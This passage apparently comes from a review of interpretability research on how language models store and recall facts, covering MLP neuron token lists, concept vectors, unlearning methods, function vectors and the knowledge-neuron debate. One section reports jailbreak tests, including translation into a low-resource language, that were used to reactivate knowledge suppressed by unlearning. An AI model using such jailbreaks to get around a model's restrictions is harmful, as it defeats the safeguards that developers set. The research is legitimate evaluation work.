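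The MLP layers added 0.43 to 0.68 for questions about sports teams but only 0.16 to 0.23 for questions about positions held, such as political offices. Information written earlier, at the subject's token position, matters more for positions held. Niwa and colleagues studied whole layers, so their results don't show whether individual neurons have readable lists.

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for lists of three cities, songs or films, and analyzed only the cases in which all three answers were correct. From the middle layers onward, MLP updates at the last position raised the logits of all three answers much more than attention did directly. When they blocked attention from the last position to the subject, the MLP updates raised these logits less, so the effect depended partly on the subject. But they tracked only the subject and the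 three correct answers, so their analysis would miss it if the MLP layers also promoted cities in other countries.

### How much of the answer is readable

For capitals, the MLP layers at the last position supply roughly a third to a half of the answer's score, judging by Pythia 2.8B and Llama 7B. The range across other answer types is wider. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this contribution comes from neurons with readable token lists. In Llama 7B, much of the net contribution probably does, because the top 100 MLP neurons have a higher total score than the whole set, and most value neurons have lists related to the predicted token. But a readable list often shows only the type of answer, for example that the model is about to name a capital but not which one.

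Even a neuron that clearly promotes "Warsaw" may not store the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Suppose earlier layers have already retrieved "Warsaw" and attention has copied a faint trace of it to the last position. A strengthening neuron that detects the trace and adds more of the same direction would make a large direct contribution, although its weights contain nothing about Poland. Yan and Jia say that they can't reliably separate recalling knowledge from amplifying knowledge already in the residual stream.

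Measuring direct contributions can also credit MLP layers with information that attention supplied. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports that some late attention heads in a Gemma model had almost no direct effect on the sign of an arithmetic answer. But removing them changed how strongly the model preferred one sign, because they acted through later MLP layers.

The MLP layers' push on a token can change even when the relevant fact hasn't. In Yan and Jia's experiments, once a model has listed Beijing as a city in China, late MLP layers lower the logit of "Beijing", which helps the model avoid repeating it. The lower logit doesn't mean that the model has lost the fact.

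An answer can be stored in a different layer from the one where it becomes readable. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that blocking early MLP layers sharply reduced recall in GPT and Llama models. These layers come long before the ones where the logit lens usually shows an answer. In Qwen and DeepSeek models, blocking early attention layers also had a large effect.

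The gap is easier to see with an inserted fact, because researchers know which weights they changed. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) gave the 48-layer GPT-2 XL the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, "South" (the start of "South Africa") became the top token at layer 42. They then used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer, on layer 17 to make the model answer "Germany". "Germany" did not become the top token until layer 24.

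## Factual knowledge that token lists reveal and miss

At the last position, MLP neurons often promote capital cities in general, so their token lists show the type of answer more clearly than the fact itself. Researchers have also started from a subject, such as Harry Potter, and searched a model's weights and states for related tokens.

A match can support claims of very different strength. Take the fact that J. K. Rowling created Harry Potter:

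1. A neuron's token list contains words for the fact, such as "Harry" and "Row" (the start of "Rowling").
2. The model needs the neuron to state the fact.
3. The list covers the fact, so a reader could learn from it that Rowling created Harry Potter and not just that the two names go together.

We can check that the list contains the words by reading it, but finding out whether the model needs the neuron requires an intervention. Coverage is the hardest claim to support, because a list of tokens has no grammar to show how they are related.

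### Concept vectors

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched for concept vectors, value vectors whose lists are about a single subject. They wanted to check whether methods for making a model forget a subject change the weights that seem to encode it. They used the chat version of Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B, each of which has 352,256 value vectors, and narrowed these down in four steps:

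1. In each layer, they ranked the value vectors by their average static score over the whole vocabulary and dropped 30% of them.
2. GPT-4 read the top 200 tokens on each remaining list and scored how strongly they concentrated on a specialized topic. Lists scoring above 0.85 out of 1 went forward.
3. The researchers read these lists themselves and kept the ones about a concrete, specific concept. They took vectors only from the middle and upper layers, because the early lists were mostly general or grammatical.
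4. They damaged each vector with random noise and kept it if this changed the model's answers about the concept much more than its answers about five other concepts.

The first three steps left 130 vectors in Llama and 245 in OLMo, and 105 and 180 of these passed the last step. That is about 3 to 5 in every 10,000 value vectors. Hong and colleagues wanted clear cases and discarded doubtful ones, so this figure doesn't estimate how many concept vectors exist. The first step may also have removed good candidates, because a vector's average score has no effect on the model's probabilities.

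The surviving lists are unusually readable. One from layer 20 of Llama has "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row", "Herm", "wand" and "magic" near the top. Another, from layer 25 of OLMo, has "Olympics", "medal", "Rio", "Tokyo" and "athletes". Avrahamy and colleagues compared the lists' kurtosis with that of random neurons and found that the lists are also atypical.

### What the noise does

To measure the damage, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten simple questions about each concept and compared the model's answers before and after they damaged the concept's vector. Their main score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and a score of 1 means the answer stayed the same. After the damage, Llama's answers scored 0.53 on questions about the concept and 0.95 on questions about other concepts, while OLMo's scored 0.33 and 0.79. Damaging some other concept's vector left the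 answers almost unchanged.

Only vectors that showed a difference of more than 0.2 were included, so a gap was certain to appear. The score also falls with any change of wording, even if the answer remains correct. Still, it is striking that changing one vector out of 352,256 can have an effect this large and selective.

It is less clear that the effect comes from losing the vector's contents. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of Llama's 4,096 coordinates, so its length is about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4. After the noise was added, the average cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was 0.19, which implies the noise was about five times as long as the original vector. In OLMo, it was more than 20 times as long.

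So the procedure adds noise that overwhelms the original vector instead of removing it. Whenever the neuron fires, it now writes a large random vector to the residual stream. This could garble answers about Harry Potter even if the original vector had contributed little to them, and it would leave other answers intact simply because the neuron doesn't fire on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that each neuron fires selectively on its concept, but weaker evidence that the model's answers depend on what the neuron originally wrote. Setting the value vectors to zero would test that dependence without adding noise.

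The lists also omit much of what the questions cover. The list for the Olympic Games includes several host cities, but one question is about when the first modern Games took place. The list for Netflix includes "streaming", "library" and "buffer", but one question is about the price of a subscription. If damaging the vector changes the answer to such a question, the neuron is involved in facts that its list does not show.

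### Forgetting without changing the list

Hong and colleagues then applied several unlearning methods to each concept. Gradient difference trains the model to predict text about the concept badly while staying close to the original model on other text. DPO trains it to prefer passages about other subjects. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the concept, and MEMIT rewrites the weights of several MLP layers. The table gives average results for Llama. List overlap is the number of tokens in both the old and new top-200 lists, divided by the number in at least one of them.

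| Method | List overlap | Answers on the concept (BLEU) | Answers on other concepts (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| RMU | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MEMIT, strongest version | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Noise in the concept vector | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

The first three methods changed the answers drastically but left the token lists almost untouched. Hong and colleagues conclude that such methods suppress knowledge without erasing it, and that tests based only on a model's answers overestimate how well they work. The unchanged lists show that the vectors are still there, but lists are a limited guide to behavior, since a model can stop giving an answer while every list related to it stays the same. These methods also damaged unrelated answers so much that some of the apparent forgetting is probably general deterioration.

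Hong and colleagues tested whether the leftover vectors matter by using jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. They measured how strongly ten concept vectors activated on questions about their concepts. The average coefficient was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Their strongest jailbreak raised these averages to 4.02, 3.51 and 2.92. They interpret the increase as the jailbreak reactivating suppressed knowledge.

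The figures only partly support that reading. Gradient difference lowered the coefficient by just 14%, which seems too little to explain such a large change in the answers. The jailbreak also raised the coefficient by about the same amount in the original model, where there was no suppression to undo. Another kind of jailbreak, translating the questions into a language with little training data, lowered the coefficient in all three models.

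Damaging the vectors directly made jailbreaks less successful. For the same ten concepts in Llama, Hong and colleagues could keep the score on jailbroken questions about the concept down to 0.05 while scoring 0.7 to 0.8 on unrelated questions. When the other methods preserved unrelated answers equally well, the score on the concept was more than 0.4 higher. The noise may help because a prompt that makes the neuron fire more strongly also makes it write more noise.

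A concept vector can also encode other subjects, and it can be one of many vectors that encode the same concept. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues therefore split MLP vectors into smaller features before editing out those tied to a concept, in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*.

### Attributes of a subject

The vocabulary reading can also look for facts in the residual stream at the subject, before the model reaches the end of the question. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, read the state at the subject's last token in each layer and calculated its attributes rate:

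attributes rate = top tokens that are attributes of the subject / all top tokens inspected

If 20 of the top 50 tokens for "Poland" were attributes such as "Warsaw", "Polish" and "Baltic", the attribute rate would be 40%. Geva and colleagues found that the subject's hidden state gains many such attributes as it passes through the layers. Early MLP layers are responsible for most of this increase, and blocking their updates lowers the rate. Reading the last position misses their role in recall because they act on the subject long before the model produces an answer.

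The rate is the share of the list that is true of the subject, so it can be high even when the list omits nearly all the facts the model can recall about that subject. In the invented example, if the model could answer 1,000 questions about Poland, each with a different one-word answer, the 20 attributes would cover 2% of them.

A token list also doesn't show how an attribute relates to its subject. Finding "Warsaw" in the state for "Poland" doesn't show whether the model treats it as the capital, the largest city or the site of an uprising. The list would look the same if the model had only learned that the two words often occur together. Some matches will also be accidental, and scoring each list against the attributes of a different subject would show how many.

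### Answers that don't fit on a list

Token lists work best for facts whose answer is a single distinctive token. Many answers span several tokens, though, and the list can show only pieces of them. Some pieces are easy to recognize in context, such as "Herm" and "Hog" beside "Harry", but "South" by itself could begin South Africa, South Korea or South Dakota.

Benz and colleagues give an example of how this complicates reading a state. In their test of Elon Musk's birthplace, the first sign of South Africa was the token "Cape", which reached eighth place three layers before "South" ranked first. They suggest that "Cape" stands for Cape Town. If so, it is associated with the country but isn't part of the answer, since Musk was born in Pretoria.

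Numbers can be even harder to read from token lists. Llama 2 splits them into single digits, so none of its lists can contain the year 1955. A neuron that helps the model give the founding date of McDonald's could at most promote a digit such as "1" or "5". Chen, Dejl and Toni point out that earlier work on locating facts dealt mostly with answers about entities, often single tokens, in smaller models. They developed a method for finding neurons relevant to longer answers.

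Relations are different because they require a computation. To apply the relation "capital," the model has to go from a country to one particular city. A vector that triggers that computation has no obvious reason to resemble the word "capital" or the name of any city.

Facts can also be spread over many neurons. Chen, Cao and Chen (2024) describe "degenerate" knowledge neurons, separate neurons that can store the same fact. A search for readable lists would find several of these, but removing one might leave the answer unchanged even though its list contains the right word. A fact could also depend on neurons that each promote the answer too weakly to bring it near the top of their own lists, even though their summed output ranks it near the top. A search for readable lists would find none of these neurons.

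Some vectors affect the output only through later layers. In the census by Oh and colleagues, only one neuron in twelve clearly changed the logits, and most of the query neurons that Yu and Ananiadou found had no readable token list.

### Vectors that steer a model but can't be read

Researchers can study vectors of this last kind more easily by building them. A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built function vectors for 12 tasks, including naming capitals, forming plurals, translating into Spanish and giving a word's first letter. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

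For each task, Nadaf took 15 prompts with worked examples and the same prompts without them, and subtracted the average states at the last token:

function vector = average state with examples − average state without examples

Todd and colleagues derived earlier function vectors from the outputs of selected attention heads. Nadaf's come from the whole residual stream, so they mix the outputs of attention and MLP layers. Neither kind is the value vector of a single neuron.

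The vectors worked well when added to a prompt without examples. The base Llama named the right capital 8% of the time without help, 84% after five examples and 67% with the vector, averaged over eight wordings of the question. Nadaf also gives 88%, the result for the best wording. These figures are favorable because Nadaf tried many layers and strengths and kept the best.

Yet the vectors' own token lists were mostly meaningless. Even for tasks with over 90% accuracy, the top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aday". The average share of top tokens that correctly answered at least one question in the task ranged from 0.3% to 3.5% across models. This test is lenient, because a vector could pass it by promoting capitals in general, as many late MLP neurons do. Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry instructions for later layers. For capitals in Llama, the best layer for adding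 the vector was on average between the sixth and seventh of 32, which leaves most of the layers to carry out those instructions.

Nadaf also classified each combination of model and task as steerable, decodable, both or neither. A task was steerable if the vector gave more than 10% accuracy. It was decodable if, in at least one layer, the logit lens put the answer's first token in the top ten more than 10% of the time. Of the 72 combinations, 58 were both, ten were only steerable, three were only decodable and one was neither. The table shows some of the ten that were only steerable.

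| Model and task | Correct without the vector | Correct with the vector | Answer in the lens's top ten, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, capitals | 8% | 67% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, category of an object | 4% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, first letter | 27% | 78% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, first letter | 41% | 75% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, capitals | 2% | 27% | 6% |

These gaps are weaker evidence than they look. The lens figures come from runs without the vector, so in the first row Nadaf compares a model that outputs the capital with one that usually doesn't. The object category row falls below the 10% cutoff on average and seems to count as steerable only because one wording worked better.

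The two tests also measure different things. In the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own ranking of the next token. If Gemma's next token answered 41% of the first-letter questions correctly, the lens would score at least 41% there, but it scores 8% at most. The accuracy test probably gives a higher figure because it accepts the answer anywhere in the next few tokens. For first letters, it looks for a single letter in up to three tokens of text, and it will often find one by chance.

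The same mismatch could explain a result that Nadaf attributes to different mechanisms in different model families. With the vector added, the lens still showed the capital in at most 8% of cases in the base Llama, while in the instruction-tuned Mistral the share for object colors rose from 1% to 92%. Llama may write a few words before the capital, while Mistral gives the color immediately. It is also possible that the vector works in Llama in a way the lens doesn't show.

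Two stronger decoders only partly narrowed the gap. A simplified tuned lens recovered one of 14 cases (Nadaf's count is higher in this test). A small neural network trained on the states recovered five of the ten. Three of the five it missed concern the colors of objects. So few colors are common that a network trained on shuffled labels did just as well on these, so the test couldn't have detected the answer even if the state contained it.

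The incoherent lists are still the most reliable result, because they don't depend on how anyone scored the answers. If a vector that raises accuracy on capitals from 8% to 67% can have a meaningless list, so can a value vector in an early or middle layer that has a similar but smaller effect. An incoherent list therefore isn't evidence that a neuron plays no part in recalling a fact.

### Knowledge or patterns of words

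Even when researchers connect neurons with a fact, they disagree about what those neurons contain. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a fact is stored in a handful of "knowledge neurons", which they found by measuring how much each neuron's activation affected the answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar. They reasoned that if it finds neurons for "these" and "those" as easily as for the capital of Canada, it probably isn't finding something special to factual knowledge.

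For each neuron, the procedure raises the activation w from zero to its normal value and adds up the gradient of the answer's probability along the way:

attribution = w × (average gradient of the answer's probability between 0 and w)

Niu and colleagues applied the method for finding knowledge neurons to BERT, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where replacing "those" with "that" would be ungrammatical. The method found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. It found the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those" and never for nouns paired with "this" or "that". The neurons for grammar were in the same upper layers as those for facts, and were about as concentrated.

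Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "these", "several" and "both" less likely and most singular ones more likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't a plural word but usually comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Editing the neurons changed the model's choice between singular and plural forms in at most 5.2% of sentences, though the probabilities changed a lot.

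They then used ROME to edit facts. The edits nearly always worked on the original wording, but often failed to carry over to statements that ought to change with it:

| Test after the edit | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 96–100% | 100% |
| Same fact in related words ("works in linguistics", "is a linguist") | 52% | 58% |
| Same fact reversed ("the capital of Canada is Rome", "Rome is the capital of Canada") | 24–25% | 33–34% |

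Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They think the final answer depends on the rest of the model, including attention.

Their evidence is strong against the idea that a few neurons hold a fact in a form the whole model uses, but less decisive about whether those neurons hold any knowledge. A model can keep its answer after losing two neurons because others support the same answer, as experiments on redundant groups have shown. The reversed test also allows another correct answer. After the edit about Canada, GPT-2 XL continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", which is still true. An edit's failure to transfer may also result more from ROME than from how the model stored the original fact. The inserted birthplace that Benz and colleagues tested surfaced much earlier than the original one, so the model evidently processes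 the two differently.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge". People who require knowledge to still apply when a fact is reworded or reversed will say that these neurons don't have it, while those who only want to know which weights help produce "Ottawa" can accept all of the results and still use the name "knowledge neurons".

Later work has moved closer to Niu and colleagues' view of localization without adopting their conclusion about knowledge. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Localization* that assigning each fact to a few neurons is too rigid and neglects how the model retrieves it. Concept vectors give some support for localization, since damaging one changes answers to many differently worded questions about its subject. But those questions range from an author's name to a subscription price, so they test whether a neuron is connected to a topic,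 not whether it stores a particular fact.

The token lists may still be accurate. Niu and colleagues chose their neurons by attribution, without reading the neurons' token lists, and a neuron that stores a "token expression pattern" should have a list of words that tend to go together. The "Harry", "Row" and "wand" list fits that description as well as it fits a stored concept. To tell the two apart, someone could set that value vector to zero and ask the model who created Harry Potter, which character Rowling is best known for, and who wrote the books about a boy wizard at Hogwarts. All three answers should get worse if the neuron held the fact, while the damage should depend on the wording if it held a pattern of words.
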